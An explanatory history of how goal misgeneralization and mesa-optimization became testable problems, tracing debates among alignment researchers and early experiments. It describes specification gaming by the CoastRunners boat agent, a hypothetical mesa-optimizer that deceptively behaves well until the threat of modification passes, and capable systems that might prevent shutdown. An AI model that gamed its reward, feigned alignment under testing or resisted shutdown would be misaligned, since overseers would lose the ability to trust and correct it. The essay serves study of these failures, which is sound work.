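# How goal misgeneralization became a measurable problem in machine learning, 2020 to 2022

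## The worry about learned optimizers in 2019, and why it was hard to test

Goal misgeneralization is a failure of machine learning in which a trained system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its designers trained it for. Researchers settled on the name around 2022, but the idea grew out of an older, more speculative worry that training might produce neural networks with their own internal search process, aimed at objectives nobody had chosen. Between 2020 and 2022, that worry developed into a problem researchers could demonstrate in video games, gridworlds (small simulated worlds made of tiles) and language models.

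### Learning from reward

Much of this research used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. A program called the agent acts in an environment such as a video game. At each step it receives an observation (the pixels on the screen, say), picks an action, and gets back a number called the reward. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In modern systems it is a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. An episode is one run through the game, from the starting position to a win, a death or a time limit.

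Training aims at the return, which is the reward added up over an episode. Later rewards usually count for slightly less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here the discount factor, γ, is slightly below 1. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so policies that reach the reward sooner score higher.

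The return that follows an action is a noisy measure of how good the action was, because luck and later mistakes also affect the total. Many systems therefore use two components. The actor, which is the policy, chooses actions. The critic estimates the value of the current situation, meaning the return expected from there on, and training favors actions that turn out better than this estimate. Because the critic does not choose actions itself, the actor can in principle favor actions that lead to situations the critic rates poorly.

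The reward matters only during training. Once training stops and the parameters are fixed, the agent acts on whatever policy it ended up with.

### Cows on the beach

Problems arise when that policy operates in conditions unlike those of training, a difference known as distribution shift. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. An image classifier may recognize cows very well but fail when the cow is on a beach. In its training photographs cows nearly always stood on grass, so grass predicted "cow" about as well as the animal did. Grass is a proxy here, meaning something that accompanies the intended target in training but may not do so later.

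"Find the cow" and "find the grass" both fit the training pictures, so which rule a network learns depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Geirhos and colleagues isolated this effect with a toy set of images of stars and moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which were smaller, in the other two corners. A network could therefore sort the images by shape, by number of white pixels or by location. People go by shape, but a standard fully connected network went by location, and it dropped to random guessing when the experimenters moved the shapes. A convolutional network, which looks for the same pattern everywhere in an image, could not have used location.

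An agent that learns a proxy for its intended goal can direct hundreds of successive actions toward that proxy, whereas a classifier that confuses grass with cows only produces a wrong label.

### A search inside the network

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) gave this possibility its first systematic treatment, for one kind of system. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and rates the resulting positions is an optimizer. A bottle cap is not, even if it keeps water in well, because the search for a good design was done by its designer and not by the cap.

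Training is itself an optimizer in this sense, since it searches through parameter settings for ones that score well. If the network it finds also runs a search, there are two optimizers, one inside the other. The authors name the inner one a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word they gloss as "below", and its objective the mesa-objective. No programmer writes the mesa-objective down. The paper sums up the relation in two lines:

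$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \, \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big), \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \, \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big)$$

Training selects the parameters θ whose policy π scores best on the training objective, $O_{\text{base}}$. The network selects that policy using its own objective, the mesa-objective, $O_{\text{mesa}}$. Training scores only behavior on the training tasks, so it can select any mesa-objective that produces good behavior there.

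This gives two alignment problems. Outer alignment means making the training objective match what the designers want. Inner alignment means making the mesa-objective match the training objective. The paper illustrates an inner alignment failure with an agent that is rewarded for reaching a door in a maze, where every door in training happens to be red. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to a blue door, or it may fail to do anything sensible. It may also make its way efficiently to the red objects, which would be an example of the general problem the paper describes, in which a system's "capabilities might generalize while its objective does not".

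Why expect a network to contain a search in the first place? Tic-tac-toe needs none, since a few rules play it perfectly, but the best chess and Go programs of the time used a search that humans had built in. Hubinger and colleagues argue that variety favors search. Suppose training has a fixed budget of optimization, P, and must cope with N kinds of situation that each call for a different policy. Building a network capable of x units of search costs f(x), and the rest of the budget goes into ready-made habits, spread over all N situations. Each situation then benefits from

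$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

As the number of environments (N) grows, less optimization goes into tuning the agent's habits for each one, while its learned search applies in full in all of them. "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls this a toy model with questionable assumptions, which is fair because it treats optimization as a quantity that can be transferred from one process to another.

### Why a proxy might win

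The paper then lists factors that would make a mesa-optimizer more likely to pursue a proxy. The most basic is that the training data may fit many objectives equally well, as in the maze, and far more of those objectives are wrong than right. Even data that could distinguish two goals may fail to do so in practice. Suppose an agent earns reward when a lamp lights up, and pressing a button lights the lamp ten seconds later. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp, not the button press. Yet an agent that values button presses and an agent that values lamplight will both press the button as often as they can, so they get the same score in training.

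Proxies also save work. An agent that cared only about the training objective would have to work out repeatedly which of the things around it serve that objective, whereas training can build in the useful subgoals beforehand. "Risks from Learned Optimization" illustrates this with evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes, although humans care about food, company and avoiding pain. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to reason that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. The proxies worked well enough in ancestral conditions, but some people now decide not to have children. The paper presents this as an evocative analogy that is unlikely to survive close scrutiny.

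Simplicity also favors proxies, because neural networks tend to learn simple functions and some of the many available proxies are probably simpler to represent than the real objective. The usual training methods also improve a network in small steps, each of which has to help given what the network can already do. A network that pursues the real objective may need everything a network pursuing a proxy needs, plus a model of how the proxies relate to that objective, so training is likely to produce the pursuit of a proxy first. A small network may be unable to represent the objective faithfully, but a large one has more room for a search to develop.

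None of this rested on an experiment, and the authors describe their work as speculative. The factors also differ in how much they depend on search. An ambiguous maze and a pull toward simple solutions would affect any trained policy, even one that does no search, and researchers soon disputed whether the idea needed search at all.

### The boat race

Outer alignment already had a prominent example in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, which describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect that aim. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timed so that it hit them just as they reappeared.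 Its score averaged 20 percent above that of human players, even though it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track.

Failures of this kind are called specification gaming. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it as behavior that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and by then they had collected around 60 examples. They attribute the boat's behavior to reward shaping, which means giving an agent intermediate rewards on the way to the real goal, although OpenAI describes the points as the game's own score. Either way, the fault lay in the reward. Anyone who watched the agent train could see the boat going in circles, and the obvious fix was a better reward.

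In the red-door maze, the reward is correct. The agent earns it in training by going to doors, as its designers hoped, and watching it reveals no problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) later distinguished goal misgeneralization from specification gaming on the grounds that it can happen under a correct specification, whereas specification gaming requires a flawed one. The distinction is not entirely clean, because Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the specification, and by that usage a maze with only red doors is badly specified too. A system can also have both faults at once, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out.

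The clip of the burning boat was very useful for persuading other researchers because it was funny and took seconds to understand. Krakovna and colleagues were still showing it in 2020. For inner alignment, researchers could only point to a paragraph about a hypothetical maze.

### What nobody could check

Hubinger and colleagues deliberately left out concrete examples. They expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, so producing it sooner would probably have required an artificial setup. Recognizing it would have been even harder. Under their definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, which cannot be determined from its outward behavior alone. An experimenter would have had to establish that a search was going on somewhere among a network's parameters, then work out what the search was for. The interpretability methods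 of the day, meaning techniques for working out what a network computes, were too limited for that. Hubinger and colleagues also acknowledged that no general and precise definition of an optimizer existed, so it was unclear what to look for. An internal search is easy to identify in a chess program with an explicit tree of moves, but no one could say what would count as one in a network's many layers of multiplications.

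Even if someone had built the maze and the agent had walked to the red objects, as in the failure the paper described, this would not have shown that the agent was a misaligned mesa-optimizer. The agent might have represented the goal "reach something red" and planned a route there, or it might have had a set of reflexes, such as turning toward red and walking on, that training had tuned until they worked. Both could produce the same behavior, so someone would still have had to find a search process inside the agent.

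The closest existing systems raised the same difficulty. The paper cites two projects whose networks seemed to run a learning procedure of their own. In one, the researchers argued that their network must be doing so because it coped with widely varying tasks without retraining for each. That may well be right, but it infers an inner algorithm from outward performance. Good behavior could also mislead. In the paper's most alarming scenario, a mesa-optimizer models its own training and behaves as its trainers want until the threat of modification has passed, so it would easily pass behavioral tests.

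The 2019 paper did include one concept that can be applied without looking inside a system, the behavioral objective. This is the objective a system appears to optimize or, more formally, the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward from observed behavior) would recover. But everything has a behavioral objective, even a bottle cap, which perfectly optimizes the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

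Daniel Dennett's *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) offered a way to exclude such empty cases. It describes a strategy for predicting what a system will do by attributing beliefs and desires to it and working out what a rational agent with them would do. Any system whose performance this strategy predicts and explains counts as an intentional system, "whatever its innards". Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adopted this criterion for the first experiments, which used video games. In their usage, a system has a behavioral objective if describing it as pursuing that objective helps to predict its behavior, whether or not it represents the objective internally. The bottle cap does not qualify, because "it will do what it does" predicts nothing. If "it goes to red things" predicts the maze agent's path through new mazes and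 "it goes to doors" does not, then the agent's behavioral objective is reaching red things, and a record of its routes is enough to establish this.

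## 2019 to 2021: separating competence from goals, and the dispute over internal search

Machine learning researchers usually measure robustness, a system's ability to keep working under distribution shift, with a single number: the gap between its score in training and its score in new situations. In the maze with blue doors, an agent that walks into walls and an agent that heads straight for the red objects both score badly, since neither reaches a door. In August 2019 Vladimir Mikulik, one of the authors of "Risks from Learned Optimization", suggested in a short note called *2-D Robustness* that researchers should think about two quantities instead. One is whether the system's capabilities survive the shift, and the other is whether its objective does. The maze gives an example of each combination:

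| | Objective survives | Objective does not survive |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities survive** | The agent goes to the blue door | The agent goes efficiently to a red object |
| **Capabilities do not survive** | The agent aims for the blue door but gets stuck on the way | The agent aims for a red object and gets stuck on the way |

The top right cell is goal misgeneralization. Mikulik treated the bottom row as one kind of failure, in which the system "simply breaks".

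More robustness is always better when it is measured on a single scale, but it may not be when competence and goals are measured separately. If engineers make the maze agent better at finding its way through unfamiliar layouts but it still heads for red things, it will reach the wrong place more reliably. In a very capable system, the skills that carry over might include preventing people from shutting it down, so Mikulik thought that total confusion might be preferable for some systems.

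A textbook by CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, still teaches capability robustness and goal robustness as independent variables. Mikulik was more cautious and admitted that there was no obvious way to measure either one. A reader later proposed a procedure in the comments. It would use inverse reinforcement learning to infer which reward the system seems to pursue in the new situation, then train a fresh system until it does equally well on that reward. If the fresh system needs many training steps, the original has kept a lot of capability. But the proposal depends entirely on its first step, and there was already a proof that this step has no unique answer.

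### Splitting behavior into skill and goal

An agent's behavior depends both on its aims and on how well it pursues them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied whether an observer can separate the two. They were interested in inferring human preferences, but their mathematics covers any policy. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which is a function that turns a reward into a policy and includes all the agent's mistakes and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy π:

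$$p(R) = \pi$$

For any policy and any reward, some planner maps the reward to the policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output that policy. Observing more of the agent's behavior does not help identify its reward, since the argument already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this fails too, because three absurd explanations are always available:

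- The agent has no preferences (its reward is zero everywhere), and its planner outputs π regardless.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for exactly the action that π takes in each situation and 0 for any other, and its planner greedily takes the best immediate reward.
- The agent has the reverse of that reward, and its planner always takes the worst option.

Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. Any such pair is enough to compute the policy, so no pair can be much shorter than the policy's own shortest description. The three absurd pairs add only a few lines to that description, so they are close to the minimum. A sensible account of a person, with real preferences and a particular set of biases, contains more information, so it needs a longer program. Reversing both the reward and the planner in any sensible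 account also produces another account of about the same length. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that an observer needs "normative" assumptions about the planner or the reward, which no observation can supply.

In the maze, then, an agent that ends up at a red object might be competently seeking red things, or it might be seeking doors with an odd bias toward red. Commenters on Mikulik's note discussed this problem. One reader asked for an example of a capability failure that was not also a failure of the objective. Another, who had worked on robot planning, described robots that search for a good path using a hand-written reward. The search often gets stuck on unfamiliar tasks, and because people wrote the reward, they know that the search is at fault. But the same commenter also brought up Armstrong and Mindermann's result, and the first reader asked why, given that result, two dimensions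 were any better than one.

The commenter replied that the theorem rules out only naively inferring goals from behavior without further assumptions, and that people usually have more information. They can often tell whether someone is failing through incompetence or pursuing other aims. Researchers can also fine-tune a model or change its prompt to test whether it really lacks an ability it failed to show. The commenter added that the distinction is worth the effort because capability failures will probably shrink as systems grow, while alignment failures may get worse.

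This reply works well for trained agents in small environments, where an experimenter knows the training reward and can change one thing at a time. If an agent finds its way through new mazes with red doors and goes wrong only when the door is blue, it would be odd to conclude that it has lost the ability to navigate. Assuming that door color doesn't affect this ability is still a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, though a mild one. The assumption is stronger when the new situation is also harder, because a loss of skill could then plausibly explain the failure.

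### Where "malign generalization" came from

Mikulik connected the two kinds of failure to a distinction that Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, had drawn in February 2018. Christiano separated benign failures, in which a system meets a situation it cannot handle and performs poorly, from malign failures, in which it stays competent but works toward an unintended goal. A benign failure can still be disastrous when the stakes are high, but it does not systematically favor any outcome. Christiano acknowledged that the distinction can be unclear. Suppose a system predicts what a person prefers and then searches for the strategy that best satisfies the prediction. A small error in the prediction is only a failure of competence, but it causes a powerful search to work against what the person wants.

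Hjalmar Wijk built on this in *Tabooing ‘Agent’ for Prosaic Alignment* (2019), where "prosaic" refers to AI built with roughly the methods already in use. Wijk wanted to state the alignment problem without relying on words such as "agent", "goal" or "optimization". In Wijk's simplified picture, training draws random models from a starting distribution until one passes a test. The test can cover only a small fraction of the situations the model will meet later, so the starting distribution strongly influences what the model does in the rest.

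Different tests lead to different failures. With no test at all, the model acts at random. A small, demanding test with only a weak preference for simple models produces overfitting, where the model does well on the test cases and badly elsewhere. A well-chosen test for a limited task produces a model that works on the task and fails harmlessly outside it. Wijk put the successful systems of the time in this category. Malign failures become a risk when the tests cover more and more general tasks and the starting distribution favors general solutions. Failures become rarer overall, but a model that does fail may do so competently. Wijk thought the problem was hard mainly because progress toward robust generalization looks so much like progress toward malign generalization.

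Wijk's example is a robot for cleaning up garbage dumps. Engineers test designs in simulation and release the first one that clears all the garbage. At a real dump, the robot clears the garbage by building self-replicating nanobots that go on to consume the Earth. It knows only how to build these particular machines out of junk. This is a malign failure, but the robot need not have a goal other than clearing garbage. Malign generalization was therefore a broader category than goal misgeneralization.

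Wijk nevertheless reached a view close to that of Hubinger and colleagues. Wijk hypothesized that sufficiently general tests and a strong preference for simplicity will mostly produce models that internally maximize expected utility, meaning that they choose the action with the best average outcome on some scale of their own. Wijk thought this would be good news, because researchers could then concentrate on understanding one kind of system. The hypothesis remained in doubt because real agents have limited computing power and are part of the world they reason about, either of which might lead training to produce other kinds of model.

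### Barnett's case against "mesa-optimizer"

In December 2019 Matthew Barnett argued that alignment researchers should talk about malign generalization and treat mesa-optimizers as a special case. He defined malign generalization by its result: a system trained for one thing does another in deployment, with an outcome worse than total failure. He posted the argument on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research, where several of the people whose work he discussed replied in the comments.

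The 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer requires an internal search guided by an explicitly represented objective. Barnett objected that this seemed to exclude humans, even though they were the standard example of the problem. By Barnett's estimate, a person making a decision usually considers three or four alternatives at most, and by then habit has already largely determined the choice. Barnett also objected that the definition excluded simple networks that fail in just the way people feared, such as a small network trained in the keys-and-chests environment, a maze game in which an agent needs keys to open chests. The network might only follow walls until a key comes into view and then move toward it. To an observer this would look like a preference for keys, although nothing inside the network compares plans.

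The definition mattered because it affected which safety methods looked promising. Researchers could try to find a dangerous system's objective with interpretability tools and check it, but this plan would fail, however good the tools were, if the system contained no explicit objective.

Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to the forum, objected that the September 11 attackers had surely searched through possible plans for ones that served an explicit aim. Dai also asked what a realistic case of malign generalization without mesa-optimization would look like. Barnett conceded that the post had not argued this point adequately. Its only support was an inference from humans, who are dangerous and, on Barnett's reading, are not mesa-optimizers. Dai's example weakens that inference, because the most dangerous things people do tend to involve a lot of deliberate planning.

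Another commenter made a related point with a story about three prisoners. Alice thinks only about escape. Carol spends her days reading and talking to people, though she would walk through an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the remaining hour working on an escape plan. Bob's psychology is mostly like Carol's, but he poses the same problem as Alice for the prison's architect. If five layers of security each work 90 percent of the time and fail independently, they will hold Carol with 99.999 percent certainty, but Bob will look for a way to make all five fail at once. So a system may be dangerous even if only a modest part of its behavior comes from searching for ways to achieve a misaligned goal. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter summarizing alignment research, replied that Bob also illustrated Barnett's practical point, since a tool designed to read a single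 objective out of a pure optimizer would probably not work on him.

### The red-seeking lunar lander

Barnett answered the request for an example in a second post, which readers were discussing by January 2020. The post describes what Barnett called a switch-case agent, after the programming construct that chooses an action based on which of several conditions holds. The agent repeatedly observes the world, decides which of a fixed list of states the world is in, and carries out the actions stored for that state.

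The example uses a lunar lander simulation from OpenAI's Gym, a collection of environments for reinforcement learning. The agent earns reward in the usual way for touching down on the landing pad, and what makes a patch of ground a landing pad is that it lies between two flags. Barnett added one complication, which is that in training the pad is always red. The agent might then learn the following rules:

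| What the agent detects | Left thruster | Right thruster |
|---|---|---|
| Red ground to the left | 45% | 50% |
| Red ground to the right | 50% | 45% |
| Red ground directly below | 35% | 35% |

Suppose the craft starts with the pad to its left. The first rule applies, and the stronger push on the right side tips the craft to the left until it drifts over the pad. The third rule then reduces both thrusters and the craft sinks. The agent lands between the flags and earns its reward, although the flags played no part in the landing. After training, the craft flies over terrain where the pad is blue and a crater is red. The same three rules land it in the crater. The program never generates possible actions, predicts their results or compares them against a score.

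Three rules would hardly be enough to land a real spacecraft, which must also control its speed and spin, but adding rules for those would not turn the program into a search. Barnett admitted that "catastrophic" was a strong word for landing safely in the wrong place, and suggested imagining a vehicle that drives into a red crater when it should have stopped to wait for instructions.

Barnett pointed out that the lander had no trouble locating the red ground. He said it could be described as having a different goal from its designers just as easily as being mistaken about where the pad is. The error is not purely one of knowledge, so there is no reason to expect the agent to correct itself as it learns more about its surroundings. One reader objected that both descriptions credit the lander with dispositions it does not have. By Dennett's standard, "it goes to red ground" is still a fair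 description, because it predicts the landing in the crater.

Barnett then argued that nothing limits this design to toy problems. The stored actions could be elaborate subroutines, such as one that proves theorems and one that computes the fastest route to Paris, and some could themselves search. The outer loop would still select which to run, and it could still select badly in a situation unlike any in training.

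### Is a switch statement an objective?

Hubinger replied that the more elaborate agent was an optimizer whose objective is set by a switch statement. He thought an objective could have one target under some conditions and a different target under others, and that interpretability tools should be able to read such a list of cases fairly easily. Barnett thought this stretched the word "optimizer" too far. Suppose someone is told to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. One could invent a strange quantity that this person is maximizing, but it would be more natural to say that the person is following an instruction. One could likewise describe a calculator as maximizing the probability of whatever its source code makes it output.

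Barnett has the stronger argument about the simple lander, because an objective in the 2019 sense is something a search uses to rank options, and the lander never ranks any. Hubinger's description fits the elaborate version well, because the outer loop sets a target and a real search then pursues it. But the fault is in the rule that picks the target, so researchers who examined only the route-finding subroutine would see it working correctly and might conclude that the agent was safe. Hubinger agreed that reading the switch statement would be part of the job. He was more worried about agents whose objectives change as a result of their own optimization. He thought that humans resemble such agents and that the agents would be much harder to untangle.

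Hubinger also made an argument that did not depend on how anyone defines an objective. He accepted that simple agents could show competent behavior aimed at the wrong thing without any search, but he doubted that such agents could become capable enough to pose a serious risk, though he said he was uncertain. Barnett answered that the subroutines can search. This shows that the misaligned part of a dangerous agent need not be a search, but it leaves open whether an agent with no search anywhere could be dangerous. Dai had asked for a realistic case, but the lander was a thought experiment about a program that Barnett had written out by hand, and nobody had yet trained such an agent.

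Mikulik took a position between the two. He wrote that the 2019 paper had tied the claim that advanced learned systems are optimizers to the claim that whatever goals they have will in general differ from the reward used to train them. He was happy to drop the first claim but wanted to keep the second. Talking only about malign generalization would lose the second claim, since that term does not refer to goals. Mikulik expected solutions to come from a definite theory of how agents work, so he thought a purely behavioral description would not be enough in the long run. Barnett replied that when a phenomenon is poorly understood, it is safer to describe what happens than to interpret it through a model that may be wrong.

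Shah thought the argument for risk needed only the possibility that an AI system's capabilities generalize while its objective does not. He defined the objective by the intentional stance, as the goal an observer would attribute to the system to predict its behavior. Internal search was one way this failure could happen. Mikulik held a similar view, but thought goals were more than an observer's interpretation, because neuroscientists can study the brain processes that play the role of goals and people experience their own motivations directly. Defining goals only by prediction leaves the question of what else they involve to later research.

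### Does training favor search?

The disagreement between Hubinger and Barnett depends partly on the empirical question of what kinds of programs training tends to produce. "Risks from Learned Optimization" had argued that training favors compact solutions, and that a search is compact because it can work out good actions when they are needed instead of storing them all. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022), a post on the same forums, disputes this. It defines search as evaluating several candidates and returning the best one. A short search program can take an enormous amount of time to run, which does not matter if only program length counts. But a neural network has a fixed budget for each decision, which in the post's example is at most 50 sequential steps, with 100 million multiplications and additions in each, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results.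 Computation spent examining poor candidates is unavailable for improving the policy directly, so training may well find a diffuse collection of heuristics instead.

The post makes an exception for randomized mazes and similar domains, where there may be few regularities to exploit and training might favor search. Evolution may also differ from the training of neural networks, because a genome has to encode the design of a brain in a small amount of information.

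John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the post had defined search too narrowly. He counted as search any general method that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. In his view, listing the options and scoring each one is only the crudest such method. People solving hard problems also search in this sense, though they spend most of their time on subproblems and analogies and evaluate few complete solutions. The broader definition matters for the safety argument because a general problem-solver aimed at the wrong target would be dangerous even if it considered only a few candidates. The post's argument about computing budgets is much weaker when applied to this kind of search.

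Later experiments gave some support to the idea that search can arise without anyone building it in. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a single wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The training was model-free, meaning the designers gave the network no explicit model of the game to plan with. Earlier researchers had noticed that the network solved more levels when it was given extra computing time before its first move. That suggested planning, but a complicated set of heuristics might have produced the same effect.

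Bush and colleagues therefore trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from the network's internal activity at each square whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes given only the board, so the network was representing its future moves. Across the whole board, the predictions formed paths that grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In one level, the network began with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers altered these internal plans, the agent's behavior changed accordingly.

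In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. Particular channels in its memory hold the planned moves for each direction, and its connections extend a path one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along the path and erase its last few steps, so the network can switch to an alternative. Wiping the stored contents of the 59 channels that carry paths cut the rate of solved levels by 57.6 percent, while wiping the other 37 cut it by 10.5 percent. Strengthening the path-extending connections by a factor of 1.4 let the agent solve a level on a 40-by-40 board, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

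These results are evidence against any general claim that ordinary training cannot produce something like search, but they do not show that it usually does. Sokoban is similar to the randomized mazes for which the 2022 post made an exception, and the network's memory has the same grid layout as the board, which made the plans unusually easy to read. An agent in a less puzzle-like environment might have no use for such plans.

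There is also a theoretical result about what competence requires. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered agents that receive a goal as an input, where a goal may be a sequence of up to n subgoals. Suppose that for every such goal the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They proved that one can then extract from its policy an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and that the error is at most

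$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where P is the true probability. The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and see which one it goes for, since a competent agent chooses the one more likely to succeed. For an event with a probability of one half, an agent that performs optimally on sequences of 51 subgoals gives an estimate within 0.1 of the truth. No such guarantee exists for agents that handle only immediate goals.

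The original proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and acts deterministically. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result beyond those conditions. Both results show that agents need to encode how the world works to be generally competent, but they don't show that agents use that knowledge to search, since they might use it through trained heuristics. The theorem also assumes a known goal, so it does not help an observer infer the agent's goal from behavior alone.

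### Two ways to divide the problem

By 2020 people were using "inner alignment" in two senses. Some meant only the problem of mesa-optimizers, and others meant any case where capabilities generalize but objectives do not. Hubinger tried to settle this in November 2020 with linked definitions. An agent is aligned if it does nothing that people would judge to be bad or catastrophic. It is intent aligned if pursuing its behavioral objective without mistakes would make it aligned in this sense. It is capability robust if it still performs well on its behavioral objective after a distribution shift.

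Objective robustness was the term for the property that the red-seeking lander lacks. An agent has it if perfect pursuit of its behavioral objective would also be acceptable by the standard of the objective it was trained on. Hubinger arranged the terms so that solving the problems on the left of each line solves the one on the right:

$$\text{inner alignment} \Rightarrow \text{objective robustness}$$

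$$\text{outer alignment} + \text{objective robustness} \Rightarrow \text{intent alignment}$$

$$\text{intent alignment} + \text{capability robustness} \Rightarrow \text{alignment}$$

The first line applies only to mesa-optimizers, since only they have a mesa-objective to align. The lander has a correct reward and flies competently, so it meets the criteria for outer alignment and capability robustness. It fails on objective robustness, and inner alignment does not apply to it. Barnett's kind of failure now fit the scheme, and Hubinger reserved "inner alignment" for systems that search. *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* (2021) explains that objective robustness requires the behavioral objective to match the training objective, while inner alignment requires the mesa-objective to match it. The post also notes that Hubinger's definition of objective robustness never explicitly mentions a change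 of situation, although the word "robustness" implies one.

In June 2021, as their team was publishing its first experiments, Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco posted a discussion of these terms. They described Hubinger's scheme as objective-focused and found a technical problem in its use of the behavioral objective. If the inverse reinforcement learning used to infer that objective assumes that the agent acts optimally, the result only restates the agent's policy, much like the second of Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanations. Every agent, even one that walks into walls, then does perfectly on its own behavioral objective, and capability failures become impossible by definition. If the method instead allows for mistakes, someone has to decide which actions are mistakes and which reflect an unusual preference. Limiting the observations does not help either, because many objectives fit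 the same record but predict different behavior later.

The alternative, which came largely from Shah, was a generalization-focused division into two tasks: getting the desired behavior on the training distribution, and making sure that the system behaves acceptably in every other situation. On this view, outer alignment requires only that the reward encourage good behavior during training, because a reward function's values in situations that never occur in training have no effect on the trained network. Koch and Langosco replaced Mikulik's two independent axes with a spectrum from systems that fail incompetently to systems that competently pursue the wrong thing. Shah had gone further and expected no clear divide between the two kinds of robustness, because performance tends to improve smoothly with more data and computing power.

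Each division suits a different kind of research. The objective-focused one suits researchers who want to look inside a network, find whatever represents its goal and perhaps change it. If they succeed, they can predict what the system will do in situations that no test has covered. This is especially valuable if the system is deceptive, because it would behave well in any test it recognized. However, the whole approach may fail if the system is a collection of heuristics with no identifiable goal.

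The generalization-focused division lets researchers start with experiments. They can train an agent, change its environment and record what it does, without first settling whether it performs an internal search. They can also draw on statistical learning theory, the mathematics of when performance on training data carries over to new data, and on adversarial training, in which they look for inputs that make a system fail and then train it on them. But behavior in one new situation may be a poor guide to behavior in the next. An agent that goes to red craters might be following the color red or some other feature that the craters share with the old landing pad, and researchers would need further tests to find out which.

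Koch and Langosco preferred the generalization-focused view for the problem as a whole, but they called their own results "objective robustness failures". They avoided the term "inner misalignment" because many readers would have thought they were claiming to have produced the first mesa-optimizer, which they had not.

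## 2021: the CoinRun experiment

Koch and Langosco's team formed at AI Safety Camp, which brings people together in small groups for research projects. The other members were Jacob Pfau, James Le and Lee Sharkey, and Shah and Hubinger gave guidance and feedback. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a post on the Alignment Forum, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) announced four demonstrations of agents that kept their skills in a new situation but pursued the wrong objective (jbkjr is Koch's username). The team called these the first explicit demonstrations of the failure, though it acknowledged that people who train such agents may already have known it could happen. The work also appeared that year at ICML, a major machine learning conference, as *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, under the names of Langosco and Sharkey.

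The team mainly wanted to convince machine learning researchers outside the alignment community, especially those who studied distribution shift. The burning boat had made the problem of badly written rewards easy to understand, and the team hoped that a game-playing agent with a correct reward would do the same for objectives that fail to generalize. Neel Nanda, an alignment researcher, liked the team's videos but found them hard to navigate. He advised cutting them into clips of 5 to 10 seconds that people could share as easily as the boat video.

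### A game that rewards general skill

An agent can competently pursue the wrong goal in a new situation only if its skills carry over to that situation, and many game-playing agents of the time had few skills that would. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, showed how misleading a good training score could be. They trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, where finishing one level led to the next and any failure ended the episode. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels. When the experimenters then drew the levels at random, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. If the experimenters had changed the goal, an agent like this would have stopped playing competently, which would have been a capability failure.

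To prevent this, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI built Procgen, a suite of 16 simple games. A program assembles every level from random choices, a method called procedural generation. An agent that meets a different level in each episode cannot succeed by memorizing a sequence of button presses, so it has to learn to recognize hazards and respond to them.

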